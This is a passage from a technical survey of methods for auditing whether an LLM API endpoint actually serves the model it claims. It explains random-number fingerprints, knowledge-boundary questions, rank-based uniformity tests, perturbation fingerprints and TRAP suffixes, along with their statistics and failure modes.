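| 37 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last two columns adds up to 0.75, so the divergence is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.75. The answer 37 contributes nothing because both endpoints give it equally often. If the suspect had instead answered 42 twice and 37 twice, the divergence would have been about 0.05.

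The score for the whole audit is the average over the k questions asked, and the tester accepts the claimed identity if the score is at most τ:

s = (1/k) × Σ JSD(P, Q), accept if s ≤ τ

To see how well a threshold can work, Bruckner collected 326,047 replies from 165 models for $34.44. The genuine trials compare a model's odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones, so any drift during collection affects both halves. The median distance was 0.140 in these trials and 0.463 in the impostor trials between different models. The equal error rate fell as the number of questions grew:

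| Questions used | Replies from the suspect | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight questions. All 40 together leave far more errors than we would expect if each gave independent evidence of equal strength, probably because a model that resembles another on one question also resembles it on others.

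Some of the remaining errors may occur because the score penalizes models whose answers are more random. Two samples of 15 fair draws from 100 numbers would share only about two numbers, so their divergence would be around 0.86 even though both came from the same distribution. Two samples from a model with varied answers therefore diverge more than two samples from a model that always answers 42, and a single threshold for all models will reject the varied model more often. Collecting more replies, or setting a threshold for each model, would reduce this problem.

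Models from the same maker often have similar most-frequent answers. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that GPT-4o mini picks 47 and 57 most often, followed by 42 and 73, the same numbers that an earlier informal test had found for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bruckner guessed a model's family by finding the other model with the most similar answers, and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method worked much better for GLM and Mistral models than for Gemini and Claude.

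Since tuning creates much of the skew, further tuning can replace it. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from a Llama model, but its answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model in the data. A long distance between two models is therefore poor evidence against shared ancestry, though a short one is some evidence for it.

### Turning a classifier into a test

*One Token Is Enough* sets its threshold from past trials on many models, so the threshold is not guaranteed to hold for a new endpoint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes IRIS, a method designed to meet a stated false-alarm rate. IRIS also tests for relays that replace the model on only some requests.

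IRIS prompts a model for short random outputs, such as a digit, a number up to 100, 16 zeros and ones, or eight digits. It describes each reply with 179 numbers, including how often each symbol occurs, how often one symbol follows another, how long the runs of repeated symbols are, and whether the reply has the requested length. When judging whether an endpoint has swapped its model, Zhang and colleagues leave out the features that depend on length and formatting, so that an extra space can't cause an alarm.

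A random forest learns from labelled replies by the reference model and possible substitutes. For each new reply y, it estimates the probability that the reference wrote it. IRIS converts this into a score for how atypical the reply is:

s(y) = −log P̂(reference | y)

A reply with an estimated probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one with 1% scores 4.61. The auditor next scores a separate set of genuine replies from the reference and sets a cut-off at the 95th percentile. About 5% of genuine replies will then count as atypical. If the suspect endpoint serves the same model, the number K of atypical replies among m requests follows a binomial distribution:

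P(K ≥ b) = Σ C(m, k) × p₀ᵏ × (1 − p₀)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = b to m

Here p₀ is the share of genuine replies that are atypical. The auditor sets the alarm threshold at the smallest b for which this probability is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. With p₀ = 5% and 80 requests, an honest endpoint gives four atypical replies on average and has a 4.7% chance of giving eight or more, so flagging at eight keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. If a relay sends 30% of its requests to a substitute whose replies are atypical 60% of the time, the overall share rises to 21.5%, or about 17 replies in 80, and the test will almost certainly flag the relay.

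The classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. The auditor uses them only to rank replies, then measures how often genuine replies from the reference exceed the cut-off. A poor classifier will miss substitutions, but it won't raise the false-alarm rate. This guarantee assumes that an honest endpoint gives independent replies, and that they exceed the cut-off exactly as often as the reference's do. An honest endpoint with a different system prompt can break this assumption.

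Even when the assumption holds, the auditor has to estimate p₀, and a small error can raise the false-alarm rate. If the true share in the example were 7% instead of 5%, the false-alarm rate would be about 20%. Increasing the audit to 320 requests would raise it to nearly 40%, because a larger sample makes the same two-point error easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a calibration check with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. For single random digits, the actual rate rose from 6% with four requests to 18% with 32.

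Another experiment mixed real replies from 17 models to imitate relays that swap models on some requests. At a nominal level of 1%, the test's false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% but was 55.7% for one pair of models. The worst cases were pairs in which the sample used to estimate p₀ contained no atypical replies. An exact binomial test with a cautious upper limit for p₀ reduced the average to 0.65%, though one pair still had a rate of 39%. An auditor who wants the stated false-alarm rate for a particular model needs many genuine replies from that model, even if the average rate over other models is good.

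IRIS sets aside as indeterminate any pair of models it can't separate well enough. This excluded 54 of 272 pairs, many of them related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. For the other 218, the test detected a 30% mixture in 85% of audits on average. It was reliable (at least 95% detection) for only about half of all 272 pairs.

Complete swaps within a family are much easier to catch than partial ones. Among six sizes of Qwen3, IRIS identified the right one 93% of the time from a single 16-bit string and 99.8% from eight strings. Models in a family differ, but a partial swap leaves too few of the substitute's replies in the sample to reveal the difference.

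### Asking for hundreds of numbers at once

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected many choices in a single reply. They asked models for 294 integers from 1 to 355, each chosen "by first instinct", and forbade tools, counting and regular patterns. They gathered 5,036 such replies from 51 recent models, with prompts in Chinese, Japanese and English.

A sequence shows the order of a model's choices, which a tally of separate answers lacks. Two models may use the same numbers equally often, but one may jump between high and low values while the other drifts slowly upwards. The fixed length also makes the tallies comparable, since three appearances in 50 choices is a higher rate than three in 294.

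The method combines two neural networks. One takes 944 statistics as input, such as the frequency of each integer and of each last digit, and the typical difference between neighbouring integers. The other is a small transformer that processes the integers in order and relates each one to those before it. Together they identified the right model for 92.7% of the 756 test replies. The statistics alone reached 91.3%, so the transformer added only 11 correct answers. Many of the 944 statistics already describe the order of the integers, so this small gain doesn't show that order is unimportant.

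Accuracy rose from 50.3% when Meng and colleagues kept only the first 32 integers of each reply to 83.6% when they kept the first 128. Zhang and colleagues, however, found no steady benefit from requesting longer strings. With three sizes of Qwen3, accuracy from one reply fell from 100% for 32 symbols to 83% for 128. Cutting a reply short only removes information, whereas asking for a different length changes the prompt, so the model may behave differently from the first symbol.

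The 294 integers also aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. A binomial test like the one in IRIS therefore can't count them as separate trials. Whole replies from separate requests are a better unit of evidence, and combining five of them raised accuracy to 97.4%.

With four or five replies, every remaining error was a confusion between models from the same maker. More replies didn't always reduce these errors. The method mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash 57% of the time with one reply and 78% of the time with five, but rarely made the opposite mistake. If the classifier rates a model's typical reply as slightly more like the other model's, averaging more replies makes the wrong answer more consistent, because the occasional reply that would have been classified correctly is outweighed. The classifier also had about twice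 as many training examples from the newer model, which may have biased it towards that model.

The 92.7% accuracy applies only to closed-set identification, since the method can't answer "none of these" and no false-alarm rate is given. Meng and colleagues also didn't control the system prompts, sampling settings or reasoning modes behind the replies. They split each model's replies at random between training and testing, so both sets probably contain replies collected under the same conditions. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from recognising those conditions, and the method might be less accurate on a new service.

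### Temperature, reasoning and wording

Random-choice methods that rely on repeating a question need a temperature well above zero, as Model Equality Testing does. At temperature zero, only asking different questions adds much information. Bruckner collected a separate set of answers at temperature zero.

Low temperatures also magnify the effect of small differences between computers. Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different numerical formats. A model's most frequent number was the same on both machines in 97.4% of comparisons at temperature 1, but in only 93.2% at temperature 0.1.

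High temperatures don't remove the fingerprint. Coronado-Blázquez still found clear favourite answers at very high temperatures, and Gu and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 10 produced malformed answers before it produced a fair distribution.

A moderate change of temperature matters less than a change of model. Let β = 1/T, and suppose the model's raw scores stay fixed. For two nearby temperatures, Zhang and colleagues show that the information per draw for telling them apart is approximately:

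I ≈ (Δβ)² × V/8

V is the variance of the scores, weighted by the symbols' probabilities. Halving the gap in β therefore makes it four times as hard to detect. In one experiment, IRIS flagged a small temperature change in 8% of audits, a large one in 30%, a drop to zero in 60%, and a different model in 78%. A relay that ignores the requested temperature may pass if its own setting is close to it, but a relay that always uses zero will often cause a false alarm.

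Reasoning is harder to control. A model that thinks before it answers may settle on a number during its reasoning, which changes the distribution of its final answers. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, including OpenAI's o-series, and some endpoints where the request to switch it off had no effect, so the published error rates don't apply to them. A model that can run code can also return a properly random number, which carries no fingerprint.

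The wording of the prompt has to match too, including the order of the options. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire", and it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right".

A dishonest relay could learn to recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A common defence, which Bruckner suggests, is to reword the questions for each audit, but Bruckner left the effect of rewording to future work. Zhang and colleagues tested rewording on six models. A classifier trained and tested on the same reworded question was right at least 99% of the time with eight replies, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 75% when the classifier was trained on the original wording instead. An auditor can still vary the questions, as long as the reference model also answers each new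 version.

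## Can a model be verified by what it remembers and how it ranks words?

A model's favourite number shifts with the wording of the question, because no external fact determines the answer. Factual recall should be steadier, since a compound's boiling point is the same with or without a customer-service system prompt. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), a method from Fang and colleagues, builds its fingerprint from facts of this kind. The auditor writes a new set of questions for the one model that an endpoint claims to serve, and needs no database of other models.

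### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Most facts don't help distinguish one model from another. Every good model gets the common ones right, and a model's answers about the most obscure ones often change when the question is repeated. The useful facts are in between, where one model answers consistently and others often answer differently. Fang and colleagues tested all three kinds on four reference models. On common facts, other models gave the reference model's answer 78% to 96% of the time. On the most obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own earlier answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On the facts in between, it repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time, while other models agreed with it 44% to 79% of the time.

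A stable mistake can identify a model at least as well as a correct answer. Suppose a model always gives a compound's boiling point as 140°C when the true figure is 126°C. Other models that have learned the correct figure will answer 126°C, and those that haven't will probably give some third number.

The reference model generates the questions. In each of 15 domains, such as chemistry, astronomy and the release years of programming languages, it lists obscure names with their values. Software turns each pair into a sentence with a blank, for instance "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is __ °C." Each domain has its own definition of a match. Boiling points may differ by 3 degrees and drug half-lives by 10%, but release years must match exactly.

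Two filters then narrow the set of candidate questions. The stability filter keeps a question only if the reference model gives the same answer three times, once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7. The contrast filter drops a question if a small, cheap model, normally Qwen3.5-9B, gives the same answer as the reference. Auditors switch the contrast filter off when it would remove too many questions, which can happen when the reference is itself a small model.

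Fang and colleagues tested what each filter contributes by drawing 200 questions at random 100 times. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, the audit detected Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 99 draws, but in only 49 without the stability filter. With Sonnet 4.6 as the reference, it detected DeepSeek-V3.2 in 95 draws, but in only 38 without the contrast filter. The choice of contrast model can also matter. Microsoft's Phi-4 worked as well as Qwen, but with questions screened using Llama 3.1 8B, the audit never detected GPT-5.4 substituted for Sonnet 4.6.

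### Turning self-disagreement into a cut-off

Even after filtering, the reference's answers sometimes differ from the stored ones, so an honest endpoint's answers will too. The auditor needs to know how often this happens. The answers collected during filtering can't be used to estimate the rate, because the filter kept only questions on which they agreed. KBF therefore queries the reference once more on every surviving question and counts the mismatches, k, among n valid answers.

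The obvious next step would be to treat k/n as the honest mismatch rate. But k/n is an estimate from one round of questions, and it may be flattering. IRIS, the random-number test, raised too many false alarms for some models for exactly this reason. KBF instead uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest mismatch rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. At 99% confidence it is the rate p₀ that solves:

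Σ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.01, summed from i = 0 to k

If the reference's true rate were above p₀, a count as low as k would turn up less than 1% of the time.

The suspect endpoint then answers the same questions. If K of its N valid answers are mismatches, KBF calculates how often an endpoint with a mismatch rate of exactly p₀ would do at least that badly:

p-value = P(X ≥ K), where X follows a binomial distribution with N trials and rate p₀

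A result below 5% gives the verdict "different". The test is one-sided because unusually high agreement with the stored answers is not a problem.

The threshold is based on the claimed model's inconsistency, and it limits false alarms. The true honest rate has a 1% risk of being above p₀. If it isn't, an honest endpoint has at most a 5% risk of failing the audit by chance. The overall false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 6% if the answers are independent and the honest endpoint behaves like the reference. The rate of missed substitutions depends on how many questions remain and how differently the substitute answers them.

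### The numbers for Claude Sonnet 4.6

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, KBF retained 224 questions, and the model disagreed with its stored answers 1.3% of the time, which corresponds to three mismatches. Solving the equation for n = 224 and k = 3 gives p₀ ≈ 4.41%, more than three times the observed rate. At that rate an endpoint would produce about ten mismatches on average. The audit rejects from 16:

| Mismatches out of 224 | Mismatch rate | Chance of at least this many at 4.41% | Verdict |
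|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.4% | 29% | Same |
| 15 | 6.7% | 7.3% | Same |
| 16 | 7.1% | 4.1% | Different |
| 30 | 13.4% | Less than 1 in 10 million | Different |

The first and last rows match two mismatch rates from the relay audits by Fang and colleagues. One relay selling Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 5.4% and passed, and another had 13.4% and failed. Both verdicts agree with the calculation.

The relay passed with a mismatch rate of 5.4%, four times the reference's rate in calibration, because the test used an upper bound on the honest rate. Without that bound, the test would have taken 1.3% as the honest rate and rejected any endpoint with seven or more mismatches, so this relay would have failed. The bound protects honest endpoints when calibration happens to show too few mismatches. For example, a model with a true rate of 2.5% would show three or fewer mismatches in about 19% of calibrations,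 and without the bound it would then fail about a third of its own audits.

This caution makes some substitutions harder to detect. A substitute must mismatch on roughly 10% of these 224 questions for the audit to catch it 95% of the time. Complete swaps usually exceed that rate easily, and KBF caught all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model in the main experiment. But a partial swap may stay below it. If a substitute mismatches on half the questions, a relay that sends it 8% of the requests will also mismatch on about 5.4% of the questions, so a pass doesn't rule out such a relay.

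The cut-off depends on the set of questions as much as on the model. When Fang and colleagues enrolled Sonnet 4.6 again in September 2026, they retained 436 questions, with a self-disagreement rate of 6.4%, which puts p₀ at about 9.7%. A mismatch rate of 8% would fail on the first set and pass on the second, so a published mismatch rate means little without its calibration.

Bounds are loosest for small question sets with noisy references. GPT-4.1-nano had 109 questions and a bound of 15.3%, and KBF failed to detect ten costlier models served in its place. Stronger models can answer most of the questions that a weak model gets right, so they reproduce its correct answers. A customer would rarely object to such an upgrade, but these failures show that KBF works much better when the claimed model is the stronger one.

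KBF also retries the worst failures, then excludes refusals and unreadable answers from both counts. If a substitute model refuses the questions it would get wrong, those questions are dropped and not counted as mismatches. An auditor should therefore check the number of valid answers as well as the number of matches.

### When answers go wrong together

The table assumes 224 independent answers, although KBF asks ten questions per request. If answers within a request have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mismatch count grows by a factor of about 1 + 9ρ, so it nearly doubles when ρ = 0.1. An honest endpoint with a true mismatch rate of 4.41% would then reach 16 mismatches roughly 10% of the time instead of 4%.

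Dependence between answers also makes the bound less reliable, because three mismatches in 224 linked answers are weaker evidence of a low rate than three in 224 independent ones. An honest endpoint with a mismatch rate near Sonnet's measured 1.3% would still fail only if it produced more than five times its usual number of mismatches. Endpoints whose true rate is close to the limit are most at risk of failing.

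For partial swaps, Fang and colleagues use a different test that avoids the assumption. It counts each request as a single observation, however strongly the answers inside it are linked. For request b, let A_b be the share of mismatches in a fresh check of the reference, and let Y_b1 and Y_b2 be the shares in two rounds at the suspect endpoint. The statistic is:

T = Σ [sign(Y_b1 − A_b) + sign(Y_b2 − A_b)], summed over all requests

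Each sign is +1 if the suspect did worse than the reference, −1 if it did better and 0 if they tied, so one request can add at most 2, however badly the suspect does on it. If the endpoint is honest, any of the three records for a request could equally well have been the reference's. The auditor reassigns the label "reference" at random among the three many times and rejects if the real T is in the top 5% of the resulting values. This is a permutation test like those for whole replies, with requests as the units, and it still requires the requests to be independent of one another.

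Fang and colleagues replayed stored answers and found that this test caught 95% of relays once they diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. When the substitute was in the same class as the claimed model, relays had to divert 22% to 55% of requests to be caught at the same rate. The auditor can also estimate the diverted share. If the suspect's mismatch rate is 6 points above the reference's, and a complete swap to the suspected substitute would raise it by 30 points, the relay is diverting about 20% of requests. This estimate assumes that the auditor has guessed the right substitute and that the relay treats the auditor's questions like other traffic.

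A relay that recognised the questions could forward them to the genuine model. New questions are cheap, though. Enrolling six flagship models with 3,696 questions in total cost $7.07. Fang and colleagues also tried four other formats, including conversational questions sent one at a time. In tests on five models, every format detected all ten substitutions with no false alarms. Each format had its own stored answers and calibration, so these tests don't show that a stored answer still holds when its question is reworded.

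### Ranking an endpoint's words with a local copy

KBF needs only API access to the claimed model. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a trusted copy and measure how highly that copy would have ranked each word the endpoint chose. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT), which works this way.

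Before each token, a model in effect orders its whole vocabulary from most to least probable. The top token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. RUT scores a reply y of T tokens by the average logarithm of these ranks:

f(y) = (1/T) × Σ log(rank of token yₜ)

A four-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 scores 0.45. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including the plain probability of the reply, and this rank-based score separated models best.

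A score of 0.45 means little alone, because some prompts invite more unusual wording than others. So the local copy also answers the prompt, m = 100 times, and RUT finds where the endpoint's single reply falls among the 100:

r = (local replies with a lower score + U × local replies with an equal score) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 local replies score lower and none ties, r is 0.37.

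If the endpoint runs the original model, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 replies. Over many prompts, the values of r should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. An altered model will often choose words that the original ranks lower, and then the values bunch towards 1. The even spread holds however predictable or varied a prompt's answers are, so RUT can pool results from 100 different prompts and send each one only once. The prompts come from real user conversations, which makes them hard for a relay to recognise.

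RUT measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the sorted values r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎ with n evenly spaced points:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. An endpoint with values of 0.15, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.90 scores 0.02, and one with 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 scores 0.61. The cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.46, so only the second endpoint fails.

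That cut-off comes from the mathematics of uniform random numbers, so the auditor doesn't have to calibrate it on past trials or other models. Like KBF's, it limits false alarms only for endpoints that match the local copy in everything that affects wording. Zhu and colleagues checked this by running the same models on a different graphics processor. RUT flagged Mistral 7B in 5.8% of trials and Gemma 2 9B in 6.0%, close to the intended 5%, but it flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 9.4%. Numerical differences between the processors may explain part of the excess, and so may the use of 100 local replies instead of the exact distribution.

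To measure missed substitutions, Zhu and colleagues simulated relays that swapped the model on anywhere from none to all of their requests, and averaged the detection rate over that range. With 100 replies from the endpoint, RUT averaged 64% for 4-bit copies of Llama, 59% for Mistral and 39% for Gemma. The test of Gao and colleagues averaged 63%, 50% and 21% with the same number of replies. For 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, RUT averaged 5%, the same as flagging one endpoint in twenty at random. It detected hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety training far more often, averaging 86% to 90%. Those endpoints were running the correct weights, so RUT, too, flags changed behaviour as well as swapped models.

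Comparing ranks instead of text avoids being misled by some trivial differences. One commercial endpoint for Mistral left out the space at the start of every reply, which shifted every later character by one position. The character-based test of Gao and colleagues flagged the endpoint in every trial, while RUT flagged it in 19% of trials. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the character-based test flagged it in 21%.

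RUT needs open weights because the auditor must rank every token in every reply, including tokens to which the reference model gave very low probability. A commercial API reveals at most the probabilities of its top few tokens. RUT can therefore check a company that hosts Llama or Mistral but not a reseller of Claude.

An auditor with a local copy can also run a stricter check. The token-matching test from Karvonen and colleagues normally needs a random seed shared with the provider, but they point out that it doesn't need one at temperature 0. The auditor can feed an endpoint's reply into the local copy and check whether the copy would have chosen the same token at each step. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a simpler test, which measures how probable the tokens are on average under the original model, can be fooled. A provider serving a 4-bit copy could adjust its temperature until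 that average matched the genuine model's, and the test then did little better than chance. RUT examines the whole spread of ranks, so it may be harder to fool, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that adapts to it.

### Measuring how replies change

ZeroPrint, by Shao and colleagues, compares how much slight changes to the prompt alter two models' replies. It is designed for copyright enforcement, so it tests whether a suspect model derives from a source model, and a fine-tuned copy counts as a match.

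The idea is based on a mathematical result about a single artificial neuron, which multiplies its input by a weight and passes the product through a non-linear function. Shao and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the slope of the output with respect to the input carries more information about the weight than the output does. This result motivates the method but does not prove that it works, because a language model contains an enormous number of neurons and the tester sees only text.

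ZeroPrint starts with two unfinished pieces of computer code and makes four variants of each by replacing some words with similar ones. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, or 200 requests in all. An embedding model converts prompts and replies to vectors, and ZeroPrint averages the vectors of the 20 replies. For each variant it then has a change in the prompt, Δx, and a change in the reply, Δy. It looks for the matrix J that best predicts one from the other:

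J = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖Δy − JΔx‖² + α‖J‖²

ZeroPrint averages the two matrices, one for each piece of code, to get the model's fingerprint. If the correlation between two models' fingerprints exceeds a threshold τ, it classifies one model as derived from the other.

Each matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 entries, which is too many for four variants to determine. The α term selects a solution by keeping every entry as small as the data allow, so the result is a rough estimate of the true slope. More variants improve the estimate. On LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models and modified versions of them, a related pair of models scored higher than an unrelated pair 72% of the time with four variants and 78% of the time with 14, which take 600 requests.

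*SetPrint* (November 2026) skips the matrix and compares the changes directly. It swaps neighbouring letters in five words of a prompt, four times for each of four prompts, which gives K = 16 altered prompts. For each one it computes the change in the reply and scales it to length 1, giving rᵢ for the source model and sᵢ for the suspect. It subtracts each model's average change, r̄ or s̄, then multiplies the pairs caused by the same alteration:

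score = (1/K) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

Subtracting the average removes whatever a model does after every typo, such as writing a shorter reply. The score also depends on comparing the two models' replies to the same alteration. Suppose the source model's replies move by (1, 0) after one alteration and (0, 1) after another. A suspect whose replies move the same way scores 0.5. If the suspect's two moves are swapped, it scores −0.5, although a comparison that ignored the pairing would find the two sets of moves identical.

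On LeaFBench, SetPrint ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 78% of the time with the usual 200 requests. Shuffling all the suspect's changes reduced this to 49%, which is chance, while shuffling them only among alterations of the same prompt reduced it only to 75%. Much of the signal therefore comes from how a model's reaction varies between prompts, and less from its response to a particular typo.

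Neither method supplies a general threshold. Shao and colleagues call their threshold, τ, predefined, and the SetPrint paper leaves its own open, reporting only measures that don't need one. A user could set the threshold so that 1% of unrelated pairs in a benchmark exceed it. This limits false matches, the error that would lead a model's owner to accuse an innocent company. At that setting, ZeroPrint recognised 37% of related pairs and SetPrint 40%. The 1% rate holds only if future unrelated models resemble each other no more than those in the benchmark do.

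Checking a relay requires a different threshold, because the risk is that an honest endpoint will score low. When Fang and colleagues adapted ZeroPrint to this task, they chose the threshold that maximised the share of correct matches minus the share of false ones. This rule gives equal weight to missed matches and false matches, and does not guarantee a limit on the rate of either.

### A prompt computed for one model

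TRAP (Gubri et al., 2024) comes from an earlier generation of methods and has the simplest decision rule. The tester sends one strange prompt and checks whether the reply contains a particular number.

The prompt starts with an ordinary request, such as "Write a random string composed of 4 digits." The tester picks a random target, say 4713, and adds a suffix of meaningless tokens. An algorithm developed for jailbreaking then improves the suffix step by step, using the reference model's gradients to find token replacements that should make the target more probable and keeping those that work. After 1,500 steps, the suffix usually makes the reference model answer 4713, while other models still give other numbers. Computing the gradients requires access to the reference model's weights.

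The suffix must not reveal the answer. Without restrictions, the algorithm tends to include the target in the suffix as words, Roman numerals or a translation. When Gubri and colleagues banned only digits, one suffix containing "forty seven" and "XIII" led a different model to answer 4713 every time, so they also banned 445 words related to numbers.

They built 100 suffixes for each setting and collected ten replies to each:

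| Reference model | Digits in the target | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |
| Guanaco 7B | 4 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Vicuna 7B | 4 | 97.0% | 0.01% |

A false positive here means that another model happens to give the target. The target's length serves as the threshold. A longer target is less likely to come from another model by accident, but it is also harder to force from the right one. For Llama 2, adding a fifth digit nearly eliminated false positives but made the test miss the right model almost a quarter of the time.

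The smallest false-positive rates are partly theoretical. Gubri and colleagues report the larger of the observed rate and the chance of guessing the target at random, and 0.001% is the chance of guessing five digits. Nine other models giving ten replies to each of 100 suffixes produce 9,000 replies. Even if none of these matched and all were independent, they would rule out only rates above about 0.03%.

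Using several suffixes would reduce both errors if their failures were independent. For Llama 2 with four digits, requiring at least two hits from three suffixes would then recognise the right model 99.3% of the time and cut false matches to about 1 in 80,000. But some system prompts made the suffixes fail much more often, and the same system prompt applies to every suffix, so the failures may not be independent. A service could also use a filter for unnatural text to block prompts containing these suffixes.

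TRAP did worse when Shao and colleagues later ran it on LeaFBench, recognising only 22.7% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%. Part of the drop is because LeaFBench counts fine-tuned derivatives as matches, while Gubri and colleagues designed TRAP to recognise one exact model. A suffix that relies on a fragile quirk of the original weights may well stop working once someone retrains them.

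## Why are models from the same family or vendor confused?

A fingerprinting test confuses two models when the difference between them is smaller than the variation in each one's own replies. Models from the same family are the most likely to be this close because they share some mix of training data, weights and later training. They usually share several of these at once, so you can rarely tell which one caused a measured resemblance.

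### How alike are siblings?

Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, eight with open weights and five from OpenAI. They collected 2,500 continuations of Wikipedia passages from each model and estimated the distance between every pair of models, using the distance measure from their equality test. Models were generally closer to others in their family than to models of similar size from other makers.

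This resemblance makes some swaps within a family harder to catch than swaps between families, which the test always detected. With 250 replies from each endpoint, it caught a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B in 75% of trials, and one between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 76%. Models from the same vendor aren't always this hard to tell apart. The test caught every swap between two OpenAI models, and an early GPT-4 preview was not especially close to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

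Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tried to tell siblings apart from a single ordinary reply. They gave 799 prompts to 19 models from eight families, and trained a classifier on the formatting, grammar, wording and meaning of the replies. When it had to choose among eight models, one from each family, it was right 81% of the time. They then trained it to choose between two siblings, where guessing would be right half the time:

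| Pair | Relationship | Correct from one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Two sizes, same generation | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Two sizes, same generation | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Same size, later release | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, two releases | Updated version | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Two sizes, same generation | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Different generations | 72% |
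| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Two sizes, same generation | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Different generations | 83% |
| Mistral Small, two versions | Same size, later release | 94% |

Size and family name are poor guides to how easily a tester can separate two related models. The hardest pair is one of the two that Gao and colleagues often failed to separate, although one model has almost nine times as many parameters as the other. The two models in the easiest pair have the same number of parameters.

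A classifier that is right 61% of the time from one reply can still be useful if a tester collects more replies. If its errors were independent and equally common for both siblings, a majority vote would be right about 88% of the time with 25 replies and 99% with 101. But more replies don't help when the classifier leans towards one sibling, as it did with the two Gemini Flash models that Meng and colleagues tested.

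Some prompts make even different families hard to tell apart. When Modarres and colleagues tested the eight-family classifier on prompts it hadn't trained on, it identified the correct family for 95% of replies that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote a supplied passage and 39% of those that combined supplied notes. In the last two tasks, the supplied text determines most of the reply's content, which leaves little room for a model's habits. Models from the same family have fewer distinguishing habits to begin with, so a tester who wants to separate them should probably avoid such tasks.

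A high average accuracy can also hide confusion between siblings. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in naming the base model behind a chatbot from a few turns of ordinary conversation. That average could come from a 2% error rate for every model, or from perfect results for nine models out of ten and a 20% error rate for the tenth. The second pattern would be expected if only the tenth model had a close sibling on the list.

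Sometimes the evidence supports a family but no particular member. In August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter without a named maker. Three days later, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) attributed it to Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models. The measurements fitted no candidate from outside the GLM family when the texts were long, but they fitted both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, so the paper left the exact variant open. Ox Alpha turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash.

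### Shared training data

Gao and colleagues suggest that training data, rather than size, determines which models resemble each other. Their results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have different numbers of weights, so neither can be a lightly adjusted copy of the other, and their resemblance must come from something else they share. Training data is a plausible explanation, but the two models also share a design, a tokenizer, and much of their later training. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different data.

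Shared training data could plausibly explain the confusion, at least for factual answers. If two models train on a page that gives the wrong boiling point for a compound, both may repeat the error. Fang and colleagues cite another project, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, that uses shared wrong answers as evidence of common lineage. This evidence needs some care, because unrelated vendors also train their models on much of the same public web, and those models could pick up the same mistake.

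### Shared weights and fine-tuned derivatives

The evidence for shared weights is stronger, because Modarres and colleagues changed the weights while keeping everything else the same. They took Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and fine-tuned each on two collections of maths problems, with 1,200 examples from each. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction ΔW to add to them. They could then apply any fraction α of the correction:

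W_α = W₀ + α × ΔW

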